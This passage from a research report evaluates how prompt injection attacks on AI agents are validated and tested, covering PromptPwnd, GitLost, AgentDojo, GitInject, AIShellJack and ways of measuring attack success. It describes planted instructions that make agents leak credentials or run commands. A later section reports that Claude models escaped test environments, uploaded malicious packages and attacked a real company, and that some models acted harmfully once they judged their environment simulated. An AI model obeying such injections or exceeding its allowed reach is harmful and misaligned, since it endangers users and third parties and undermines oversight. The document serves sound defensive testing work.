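Finally, a valid attack should work more than once. The number of runs needed to establish this is a statistical question, but at least one company has set a threshold for the success rate. OpenAI's safety bounty programme, opened in March 2026, pays outsiders for valid reports (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify as a hijack, text from a third party must reliably make a user's agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Reports of other potentially harmful agent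 actions must show plausible and material harm. Jailbreaks that only make a model rude, or get it to repeat what a search engine would find, don't qualify.

Fifty percent is a sensible rule for paying bounties, because the company's staff can confirm such an attack in a few tries. It would be a bad definition of a valid attack. If an attack works in 10% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

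1 − 0.9ⁿ

which passes one half at seven attempts and 90% at twenty-two. Someone who can send an assistant twenty-two emails would be quite happy with a 10% attack, unless the failures gave them away. A catalogue should therefore record the rate, and the level of success it refers to, rather than throw out everything below a line.

Google's criteria excluded wrong model output without a compelling attack scenario or feasible path to harm (Google, 2023). Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier* later announced a separate bounty for AI, with a single set of rules and reward tables. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the bounty covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is integral, including rogue actions and the theft of sensitive data. The top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000. Google's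 general bounty rules also adjust rewards for report quality, which gives researchers a financial reason to describe the set-up properly.

Bug bounty rules are only a rough guide to which attacks a catalogue should count as valid, because a company decides what to pay for partly based on what it can fix. An attack that depends on a customer's settings may be valid but earn no bounty.

### PromptPwnd: one agent shown, three described

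In December 2025 the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's report on GitHub workflows, which named Google's Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference. GitInject's developers object that Aikido claimed success with all four but demonstrated it with only one.

The Gemini CLI demonstration is fairly good. Google's own project for the tool used an agent to sort new issues, and the agent held several credentials and could edit issues. In Aikido's test, hidden instructions in an issue made the agent write its credentials into the issue's text, where anyone who could read it would see them. Daelman describes the channel, the tools, the credentials and the observed effect. Google fixed the problem within four days.

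He doesn't give the model's version, the number of runs or a control, although a control would add little for a leak like this. Aikido responsibly worked in a private copy of the project with test credentials. But strangers can't open issues in a private project, so the evidence that an attacker could get access comes from the public project's configuration, not from the test. Google's quick fix suggests that Google found the proof of concept convincing.

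For the other three products, Daelman mostly describes dangerous settings. By default, Claude Code runs only for people who can already write to the project. Daelman writes that when an owner switched this protection off in Aikido's testing, an attacker could almost always leak a privileged token, but he includes no record of the runs. An attack on Codex needs two unsafe settings at once. An attack on AI Inference needs an optional connection to tools and a successful injection.

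The critics are right about the count, but they are a little unfair about what Daelman claimed. He lists conditions under which workflows are at risk and acknowledges that only some of them had confirmed routes to exploitation. But he also writes that the problem "is not theoretical" and that it affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, so it is understandable that some readers thought Aikido had broken all four products.

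The critics' own experiments partly supported the warning about Codex. Isbarov and colleagues got a Codex workflow to leak a live access token through a pull request's description. The attack worked with gpt-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, but not with gpt-5 or gpt-5.4. A catalogue could fairly list PromptPwnd as one demonstrated attack, one attack whose evidence Aikido hasn't published, and two warnings, one of which has a later demonstration.

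### GitLost: a real leak with a broad credential

GitLost, which the security company Noma announced in July 2026, has a more dramatic effect that clearly counts as system impact. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how an attacker with no credentials opens an issue in an organisation's public project. The agent reads the issue, fetches a file from one of the organisation's private projects and posts the contents in a public comment.

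The dispute is about Noma's set-up, in which the workflow gave the agent read access to the organisation's other projects, including private ones. GitInject's developers point out that GitHub's default token reaches only the project in which the workflow runs. With that token, the same attack could have leaked only that project's contents. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) also treats the workflow as misconfigured.

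The attack also depended on a condition that has attracted less attention. The workflow started when somebody assigned the issue to a person, not when the attacker opened it. Outsiders can't normally assign issues, so the attacker has to wait for a project member or an automatic rule to do it. This may take an hour in a busy project, but may never happen if the project is neglected.

Noma acknowledges the role of permissions. According to InfoQ, it advises giving agents only the access they strictly need and warns that agents with access to many projects are especially valuable targets. Owners still have ordinary reasons to grant such access, since an agent that can't see related projects is less useful. Depending on a condition that real owners might choose doesn't invalidate a demonstration, but it does limit the claim to organisations that chose it. We can't tell from a single demonstration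 how many organisations did.

Some of the wider claims are less well supported. According to The Next Web's *GitLost*, Noma says that nobody can fix the flaw in code. This may be true of the model's tendency to follow planted instructions, but an owner can stop the leak between projects by giving the agent a narrower credential. Noma also reports that a slight change of wording got the instruction past GitHub's guardrails. Supporting that causal claim would take repeated runs with both wordings, because a model can refuse a text once and accept it the next time.

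### 496 flaws in workflow files

The evidence for PromptPwnd and GitLost includes at least one run each. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses static analysis, which examines files without running them. Its tool marks every piece of text that an outsider can write, such as an issue title, and follows it through the workflow file. The tool reports a flaw if the text reaches the prompt of an agent that can act, or if a model reads the text and its output is then used in a later command that can change something.

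The tool covered 13,392 workflows in about twelve minutes and reported 519 flaws. Wang and colleagues reviewed these by hand and judged 496 exploitable, 343 of which nobody had reported before. They call these 496 flaws confirmed, but they confirmed them by reading the files and describe no live attacks.

Wang and colleagues' method accounts for access restrictions better than its critics acknowledge. GitInject's developers argue that most workflows don't start for outsiders unless the owner enables this, but Wang and colleagues checked for such restrictions. Of 881 workflows in which an outsider's text could reach a dangerous place, they removed 362 because an effective access check blocked it. Most of the remaining flaws start with the title or text of an issue, which anyone can usually write.

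Once an outsider's text enters a prompt, the tool treats everything the model writes as under the attacker's influence. It has to assume this because a workflow file doesn't show what a model will do, but a prompt injection test is meant to check whether the assumption is true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the reported paths may be hard to exploit because of project policies, missing secrets, failed runs or undocumented behaviour.

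Two details in their data also make the total less impressive. For disclosure, they prioritized 187 of the 343 new cases, those in projects with at least one star (GitHub's version of a bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 apparently had neither, so some of those workflows may never have run. And 93 of the 519 reports came from copies of one outdated GitHub template. Running that template live once would provide better evidence about those 93 workflows than counting them does.

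The possible effects also vary widely. In an example workflow that Google published, an attacker could get the wrong issue relabelled, which is a nuisance. In 307 of the 496 cases, the path led to a shell command or another tool, which could be much worse.

GitInject concludes that most of these attacks would fail in practice. This may be right, since newer models often resist instructions in issues and default credentials limit the damage. But nobody has run the 496 attacks, so this is also a prediction. Wang and colleagues found 496 places where an attack could start, and it is unknown how many of those attacks would succeed.

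### Does a strict standard discard early warnings?

Judged by the five questions, most of PromptPwnd and all of the static analysis fall short of a valid proof of concept, but both led to fixes. Project maintainers sent Wang and colleagues 26 responses and accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. At least two cases received numbers in the public register of software flaws. Google corrected its example workflow, which more than a hundred other workflows had copied in some form. Those projects would have stayed exposed for longer if Wang and colleagues had waited until they could demonstrate each attack.

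Attackers also try attacks before there is complete evidence that they work. Microsoft (2026) observed attempts at prompt injection in public projects that use AI workflows from several vendors. One actor seemed to be using a copy of a large documentation project to test which payloads worked. None of these attempts is known to have succeeded, but they show that somebody was already interested in the channel.

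This is a serious objection, though the fixes are weaker evidence than they seem. Disabling a risky setting often takes one line, so a sensible maintainer will do it even without believing anyone could exploit the setting. Maintainers who disagreed may also not have replied.

Low standards can also make valid flaws harder to report. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that in October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. Keverenge (2026) adds in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had complained in March about hallucinated bugs and issues of little consequence. Aikido had used this programme to report the Gemini CLI flaw. During the pause,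 a researcher with an equally good finding would have had to find another way to report it.

Some of the five questions also take more work to answer than others. A reporter who has studied a workflow can state the trigger, the permissions and the versions in a few minutes, so requiring these details excludes few honest warnings, and a report without them is hard to act on anyway. A live run in an isolated copy takes more work, and a control roughly doubles the number of runs, so being strict about the demonstration could exclude many honest warnings.

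A catalogue can accept reports of both demonstrated and undemonstrated attacks and mark which questions remain open. MITRE's maturity grades don't cover undemonstrated attacks. In December 2025, a catalogue could have listed the warning about Codex as "effect not observed", along with the two unsafe settings. Isbarov and colleagues' result would then have settled whether the effect occurs with gpt-4o-mini, but the warning would have remained unconfirmed for the newer models.

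## Building a runnable test and choosing where it runs

A valid proof of concept shows that an attack worked on its author's set-up. To turn it into a test, the tester has to separate the attack from that set-up so that other people can repeat it, change one thing at a time and compare results. The tester also has to choose whether to run it on the real platform or an imitation. For some attacks, this choice determines whether the test records a success or a failure.

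### The parts of a test

A test of an attack on an agent has seven parts, shown here for the mail attack:

| Part | What it is | In the mail attack |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | What the user asks for | Summarise this morning's mail |
| Environment | The data and tools the agent works with | An inbox of made-up messages, a reading tool and a sending tool |
| Place of injection | Where the attacker's content enters | The body of one new message |
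| Payload | The specific content planted there | The attacker's text |
| Attacker goal | The effect the attacker wants | Other mail reaches an outside address |
| Scorer | Whatever decides if the attack succeeded | A program that looks for that address in the sent mail |
| Harmless baseline | The same task with nothing planted | The same inbox with an ordinary message in that place |

The first three parts make up the scenario. If the payload is separate from the scenario, a tester can try twenty payloads in one inbox, or one payload in twenty inboxes, and see which change affected the result. Published demonstrations often omit some of the parts, as Daelman's report does with the harmless baseline, and the tester has to supply them.

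The injection has to go somewhere an outsider can write and the agent will read. If the planted message is so old that the morning summary skips it, the attack fails without testing whether the model can resist it.

The harmless baseline is easy to leave out because it is uneventful, but it shows whether the agent can do the job at all. An assistant that can't open the inbox is immune to the mail attack, but it can't do its job either. Like the paired controls for code reviews, the baseline also shows how often the unwanted effect occurs without an attacker, which matters for a coding agent that routinely runs commands.

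### AgentDojo: 629 cases from 97 tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early and influential example of this design. It simulates four environments: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office suite with mail, calendar and cloud storage. Each environment is a collection of software objects, such as an inbox, filled with made-up data. The agent's tools are small functions that read or change these objects, so an agent that "sends" money only changes a number on the tester's computer.

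Some of the data contains placeholders, which the software replaces with a payload at the start of a run. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it. A test builder can use this list to see which messages or files the agent will open, and put the payload in one of them.

Each user task and attacker goal has a function that inspects the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent accomplished it. Debenedetti and colleagues had good reason not to use a language model for these checks, since an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. An earlier benchmark, ToolEmu, runs this risk with the language models it uses to imitate the tools and judge the outcome.

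Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives the 629 security cases:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

One more attacker goal in the office suite would therefore add 40 cases without adding a technique. All 629 cases in the main experiment used the same general-purpose attack, with only the goal changed. Under Truong-Le and colleagues' rule for atomic attacks, they would probably count as one attack, since a new objective alone doesn't justify splitting an attack in two. The many pairs of task and goal are still useful because they show whether the attack's success depends on what the agent is doing.

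AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The last two may not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both the user's task and the attacker's goal.

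In 2024 the models completed fewer than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened for injections. These figures are out of date, but it still matters to anyone building a test that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's lack of capability rather than its security.

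AgentDojo has a check that helps separate the two. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it also runs each attacker goal by itself, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent can't forward the mail when its owner asks, its failure to do so for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack. AgentDojo now has over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, according to the same paper.

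### GitInject: a new repository for every run

GitInject has the same parts as AgentDojo, but its environment is GitHub itself. One run has six steps:

1. GitInject creates a public repository (GitHub's term for a project) with a unique name, and adds the workflow, the scenario's source files and any secret keys the workflow needs.
2. It inserts the payload into a marked slot, such as the description of a pull request.
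3. It opens the pull request or issue, and GitHub starts the real workflow in response.
4. It waits for the workflow to finish and collects the logs.
5. The scorers inspect the repository and the agent's output. They record separately whether the agent did its job and whether the attack succeeded.
6. It deletes the repository.

Step six prevents a run from inheriting anything from the previous one, such as a configuration file left by an earlier attack. Baek and colleagues list incomplete records of an agent's state among the obstacles to reproducing published attacks. A fresh repository removes part of that problem because every run starts from the same known files.

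A tester can change the workflow, the scenario or the scorer without changing the other two. Adding a workflow takes two files and no programming. A new scenario is a short program that defines which event starts the workflow, how to set up and remove the necessary files, and how to score the user's task and the attack. A malicious scenario also defines the attacker's goal and the slots for the payload. Catalogue maintainers could reasonably require the same information for every entry they want people to test.

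The other scorers rely on GitHub's records, which don't show when a review omits a warning. A language model therefore judges the review's text, and Isbarov and colleagues checked by hand each verdict they reported.

GitInject's harmless scenarios show their value in a test of defences. Isbarov and colleagues tried several protective measures on five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks that arrive through pull requests:

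| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Not storing the access token in the project's files | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| The same, plus fewer tools for the agent and removal of Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| All of these, plus a block on contributors outside a trusted list | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Without the ordinary tasks, the last row would look like a complete success. Its measure cuts successful attacks from two to none by stopping the agent from reviewing strangers' contributions, which may be the job the owner installed it to do. Five tasks are too few to estimate precisely how much ordinary work each measure prevents, but they are enough to show this trade-off.

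Running a test live removes the need to guess how the platform behaves, but the tester still has to choose which configuration to copy. Isbarov and colleagues left the other GitHub workflows unmodified but changed the event that starts Google's Gemini workflow, because by default GitHub withholds a project's secrets from pull requests by outsiders. Google documents this alternative setting with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key is therefore a valid result for owners who chose that setting, but little evidence of the risk to those who kept the default.

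### From catalogue entries to test cases

AgentDojo uses tasks designed by hand. A team with a catalogue would rather derive tests from its entries, and three projects do this in quite different ways.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the tests in *Your AI, My Shell* from the Linux tests in Red Canary's Atomic Red Team, each of which has a description and a set of commands. They reworded descriptions that sounded hostile and put every test into the same wrapper. The resulting set, AIShellJack, has 314 payloads covering 70 ATT&CK techniques.

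AIShellJack puts each attack in a coding rule file, which holds a project's style rules and conventions. Developers often download such files from strangers, and coding agents load them as guidance. For each run, AIShellJack opens a new copy of a real code editor, either Cursor or GitHub Copilot, and loads a public codebase together with the poisoned file. It then asks the agent for an ordinary rewrite of the code, gives it up to three minutes and logs every command. All runs took place on a rented cloud machine, with the editors set to run commands without asking for approval.

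Liu and colleagues tested five codebases with Cursor choosing its own model, and four other combinations of editor and model on one of those codebases. They ran each of 314 payloads once in each of these nine configurations, for a total of 2,826 runs. Across the five codebases, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1%. On the codebase used to compare editors and models, it ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor with its own choice of model. A run counted as a success if the agent ran the intended command, whether or not the command finished. In a sample that two of the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action.

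The 70 ATT&CK techniques in AIShellJack, such as creating a user account or searching for credentials, are the attacker's goals, not different ways into the agent. All 314 payloads need the same access, arrive in the same kind of file and take effect at the same moment. They therefore count as one attack under the rule for atomic attacks, and the coverage is narrower than "70 techniques" suggests.

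They also share the wrapper, which strongly affects whether an attack succeeds. When Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the payloads with different user requests, between 15 and 19 succeeded each time. When they varied the wrapper instead, successes ranged from 0 to 19. The success rates for the full set therefore largely reflect how well one wrapper works. AIShellJack is a good test of how much damage a hijacked coding agent can do, but it covers only a small fraction of the ways to hijack one.

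In a later article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such consistent results across editors, models and programming languages point to a flaw in the basic design of these agents. The results are less uniform than this suggests. For example, payloads that aim at higher privileges on the machine succeeded 86.8% of the time on three of the codebases and 44.7% on another. The argument has better support in the published flaws that the article lists in other products and channels, including file names, web pages and connections to outside services.

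MITRE's emulation playbooks, the scripts for imitating attacks on company chatbots, begin with how the attacker gets in. Cunningham and Dotter say the supporting code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically from written instructions. MITRE also planned to connect the playbooks to Caldera, its software for running imitated attacks. Automatic set-up is a sensible priority because catalogue entries give almost no detail about the environment, and two teams that build it by hand will build it differently. But a chatbot without tools can only produce text. A playbook for one can test whether the model accepts the injection, but to test an agent it would need tools and a scorer for their effects.

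PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses whole attack chains. The researchers collect attacks on real products, generalise the payloads and insert them into tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work. In one type of task, an agent has to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Reusing existing tasks saves work and makes it harder to tailor them to the attack.

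FrontierBreach is also much more current than AIShellJack. Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. On the current leaderboard, the success rate is lowest for Gemini 4 Carbon (2.4%) and highest for Grok 4.5 (91.4%), with GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. PromptArmor ran each case five times, with all models at medium effort. The published percentages are all consistent with 210 runs per model, or 42 cases run five times each. If that is the total, Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% represents five successful runs, which could all come from a single case.

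PromptArmor sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when models look vulnerable. It advertises its attacks' high success rates against the leading models as an advantage over other benchmarks, which it says rely on outdated attacks. Stronger attacks better test what a determined attacker could achieve, but if a company selects attacks because they work, their success rate doesn't show how often an ordinary attack would succeed. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the percentages, since every model faced the same cases.

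### What three simulators missed on GitHub

AIShellJack and GitInject run real products, while AgentDojo imitates them. Isbarov and colleagues measured how much this difference matters by running the same attacks in GitInject and in the simulators AgentDojo, ToolEmu and InjecAgent. InjecAgent gives the model one malicious tool result directly instead of letting it work through a whole task.

Isbarov and colleagues wrote ten attack tasks for GitHub workflows. Six depend on something that exists only on the real machine, such as a stored access token. Two work in simulation, but the real sandbox or network rules block them. The last two are controls that a simulator should represent properly. Combining each attack with five models and two user tasks gives 100 combinations, which they call attack channels. Of these, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a corresponding live result. Fourteen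 of those 69 succeeded live and 55 failed.

Taking the live result as the truth, each simulator can be right or wrong in two ways:

| Simulator | True positives: success in both | False positives: success only in simulation | False negatives: success only live | True negatives: failure in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 10 | 47 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 |

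For AgentDojo, this gives three rates:

- missed attacks: 10 / (4 + 10) = 71.4%
- false alarms: 8 / (8 + 47) = 14.5%
- agreement with the live results: (4 + 47) / 69 = 73.9%

InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 attacks and raised no false alarms. They still matched the live results in 55 of 69 cases (79.7%), more often than the one simulator that detected any attacks.

This happens because most of the attacks failed when run live. A test that always answered "safe" would be right about the 55 failures and score 79.7%. AgentDojo correctly detects four attacks that succeeded but raises false alarms on eight that failed, so it gets 51 right instead of 55.

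Kappa, the measure of agreement that corrects for luck, avoids the problem. With AgentDojo's 12 predicted successes and the 14 real ones, chance agreement is

(12/69 × 14/69) + (57/69 × 55/69) ≈ 69.4%

and kappa is (73.9 − 69.4) / (100 − 69.4), or about 0.15. For the other two simulators it is exactly 0. AgentDojo therefore did better than its rivals, but not by much. Of the 12 combinations it marked as dangerous, 4 really were (33%), and so were 10 of the 57 it marked as safe (18%).

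Simple agreement also depends on the share of attacks that succeed live, which was 20% in this comparison. With the same rates of missed attacks and false alarms, AgentDojo would agree with the live results more often than a baseline that always predicts failure only if more than about 34% of the attacks succeeded.

The reasons for the errors are more useful than the totals. In a typical miss, the model follows the planted instruction and looks for the stored token. The simulated machine has no token to return, so the simulator records a failed attack, while on GitHub the same request returns a working credential. In a typical false alarm, the model also follows the instruction, but the simulator allows an action that the real sandbox or network would have blocked. Both errors occur because the simulated environment differs from the real one, even though the simulator records the model's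 behavior correctly. A scorer that counted the attempted tool call would measure agent compromise rather than system impact. It would probably have caught many of the misses, but it would also have raised more false alarms about system impact.

The 71.4% rate of missed attacks doesn't apply to AgentDojo in general. Isbarov and colleagues included six of the ten tasks because those tasks depend on things the simulators don't have, and they say that simulation predicts failure on them whatever the model does. The experiment shows convincingly how a simulator goes wrong, but not how often that happens with attacks chosen for other reasons. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed the three benchmarks for this setting, that their claim concerns these simulators and not simulation as an approach, and that a simulator with a better model of GitHub's machines would narrow the gap.

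The live results also depend on how the tester sets up the run. One of the two control tasks appears to be the error-log attack that works from the project owner's account but never starts from an outsider's. The simulated and live results match for this task only if the live test uses the owner's account. The simulator would wrongly predict success for an outsider, who is the attacker that matters here.

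### The case for simulation

A live GitInject run typically takes 60 to 120 seconds and uses GitHub's metered computing time. GitInject also has an offline mode that takes under five seconds per attempt, because it rebuilds the text the agent would receive and sends it straight to the model. A thousand live runs in a row would take between 17 and 33 hours, while a thousand offline runs would take less than an hour and a half. A small team with hundreds of catalogue entries and a new model to test every few weeks can therefore run many more tests offline.

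Simulators also make it easier to compare models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four environments, with the same inbox and the same bank for each model, and scored all 52 combinations the same way. On a live platform, the operator may change a default partway through testing, and the tester may not notice.

Some tests go further and leave out most of the agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) introduces threat snapshots, which isolate the moments when a weakness in the model would show. For the mail attack, a snapshot could start just after the planted message has entered the context and record only what the model writes next. This is a simple way to choose between models without the harness affecting the results, but it can't show whether the harness would have asked the user before sending.

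The best place to run a test depends on what makes the attack succeed. A simulator works well for attacks that depend mainly on how a model responds to a planted instruction. If an attack depends on stored credentials, permissions, network rules or who can start a workflow, the simulator has to reproduce those details correctly. Testers can often learn them only by running the real system, as Isbarov and colleagues did with the stored-token attack.

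Simulating every attack and confirming only the successes live can miss most of the real attacks. On the 69 combinations, a team that followed up only AgentDojo's 12 predicted successes would have found 4 real attacks and missed the other 10. A live sample should therefore include some of the attacks that failed in simulation, starting with those in which the model complied but the simulated environment had nothing to return.

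### Keeping live tests contained

The strongest argument for simulation is safety, because a successful attack on a simulated bank moves no real money. In a live test, a successful attack has real effects, so the tester has to control what it can reach.

Isbarov and colleagues did this mainly by acting as both attacker and victim in every run. They created and deleted every repository themselves, used their own keys and paid the bills. They couldn't disconnect the agent from the internet because the test needs GitHub. They left one proposed attack untested because its payload would have required content that is illegal in most countries. The remaining risk is that a successful theft can publish a working credential, since their repositories are public while they exist. A tester should therefore use only credentials that have narrow permissions and are easy to cancel.

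In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which this kind of control failed. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model received a fictional scenario and a target machine, and had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

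In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic partly blames the models, which disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real or continued recklessly. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended.

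These exercises were riskier than a typical prompt injection test because they used the agent as an attacker and ran it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. But the difference is smaller than it seems, since a hijacked coding agent in AIShellJack also runs an attacker's commands, including some that create accounts or switch off services.

Finding the failures afterwards was also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It would have taken far less work to try an outside connection from within the environment before starting the agent, and to stop the run automatically at the first unexpected connection. A test should also list the systems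 the agent may touch, and use names and addresses that belong to nobody. Anthropic has since hardened its environments, added monitoring and set requirements for partners that run its unreleased models without these safeguards.

A correct configuration isn't always enough to contain an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A tester who needs a live connection should therefore limit it to particular destinations and assume that a capable agent may try others.

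Tight containment can also make a test easier for a model to recognise. When Anthropic repeated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave in a real one.

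## Counting successes and stating uncertainty

Two tests of web-browsing agents report success figures of 86% and 86.7%, but the numbers measure different things. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions on working copies of Reddit and GitLab. The attacks partially succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. *MUZZLE* (2026) reports that attacks achieved the attacker's whole goal in 86.7% of runs. That test used only goals for which the MUZZLE software had already found a working attack, and ran each attack ten times, so its figure measures how reliably known attacks repeat, not how often a new one would work. On the same goals, WASP's fixed attack texts succeeded 20% of the time.

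### What the rate counts

*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) briefly describes WASP's two success measures. The intermediate rate is the share of runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end rate is the share in which it completes that task. Roughly, the first measures how often an attack compromises the agent, and the second how often it affects a system.

Newer tests still show a large gap between how often agents engage with an attack and how often the attacker's goal is met. In *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but met the attacker's goal in only 17.1%. Averages like these also hide differences between attacks. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with pop-ups and similar page-level attacks at most 5.4% of the time, but direct prompt injection still succeeded against it in 32.5% of cases. Testing only pop-ups would therefore make the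 model seem much more resistant to attack than it is.

The success event is half of the definition. The other half is the unit, which is whatever the tester divides by. Suppose a tester attacks a team of five agents in ten runs, five in each of two scenarios, and sends ten malicious messages per run. In six runs, three in each scenario, exactly one message works and takes over one agent. The tester could honestly report any of four rates:

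| Unit | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Agent in a run | 6 of 50 | 12% |
| Run | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Scenario, if one success is enough | 2 of 2 | 100% |

In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this problem throughout research on multi-agent systems. Of the 44 works they examined that evaluate the security of such systems, 13 compute an attack success rate. These works use different units and count different events as success, so a 60% rate in one may not be comparable to a 60% rate in another. Yang and colleagues want researchers to name the unit, as in "per-message" or "per-run" rate, and define the success event. For attacks that are supposed to spread, they also want a rate for each stage, because an end-to-end rate doesn't distinguish an attack that stops at the first agent from one that takes over several agents before something blocks it.

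*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports stages in this way for attacks that plant a false memory and wait for the agent to use it later. The end-to-end rate is a product of three rates:

end-to-end rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

The retrieval rate covers only memories that the agent stored, and the usage rate covers only those it stored and later retrieved. If the storage, retrieval and usage rates were 80%, 50% and 50%, the whole attack would succeed 20% of the time. Reporting only the storage rate would make the attack look four times as effective as it is.

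The number of tries matters as much as the unit. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method collected 392 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the second collected a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two rates are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

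Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, but the two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. An attack that gets many tries should at least do better than repeating the unmodified request.

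Success rates also depend on what the attacker knows and controls. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks on agents that search the web and write reports. Some attackers can only publish their own pages, while others can insert entries into the search results. It argues that success rates aren't comparable unless papers report what the attacker can do and what they know about the user's question and the model.

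For the mail attack, a usable result might read: "In nine of 60 runs with one malicious message each, other mail reached the outside address." Reporting these details instead of just "15%" would let a second team check the result.

### State checks and model judges

A scorer can check the environment's state for changes, or it can ask a language model to read what the agent wrote. State checks are better whenever the attack leaves a definite trace, because they give the same answer every time and don't rely on a model that an injection could hijack. AgentDojo uses state checks to avoid that risk.

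Test builders can sometimes design an attack to leave such a trace. *Meta-SecAlign* uses injections that each have a witness word, which almost certainly appears in the response if the model follows the injection and almost never appears otherwise. A program can search for that word. This works for testing whether a model follows planted text, but many real attacks have no natural witness word.

A program can't reliably judge outcomes that depend on the meaning of a text, such as whether a code review misses a flaw, whether a research report favours the attacker's product for bad reasons, or whether a summary leaves out something important. A program and a model can both be useful as scorers in one test. *Heads of Security* (2026) includes a mail assistant much like the one in the running example. A successful attack makes the assistant call the sending tool, which a program can detect. The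 test used Claude Sonnet 5 to decide whether the summary covered every relevant email.

GitInject's model judge works from a rubric written for each scenario. Isbarov and colleagues could check its reported verdicts by hand because they had only eleven named attacks, but nobody could do this for thousands of runs. They had also designed the attacks, so a reader who didn't know which runs contained one would provide stronger evidence. A larger project could give such a reader a random sample of runs.

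Hand checks matter because a judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. One real model, Claude 2.1, had a safe way of responding that judges often mistook for a harmful one, although they rarely made this mistake with other models.

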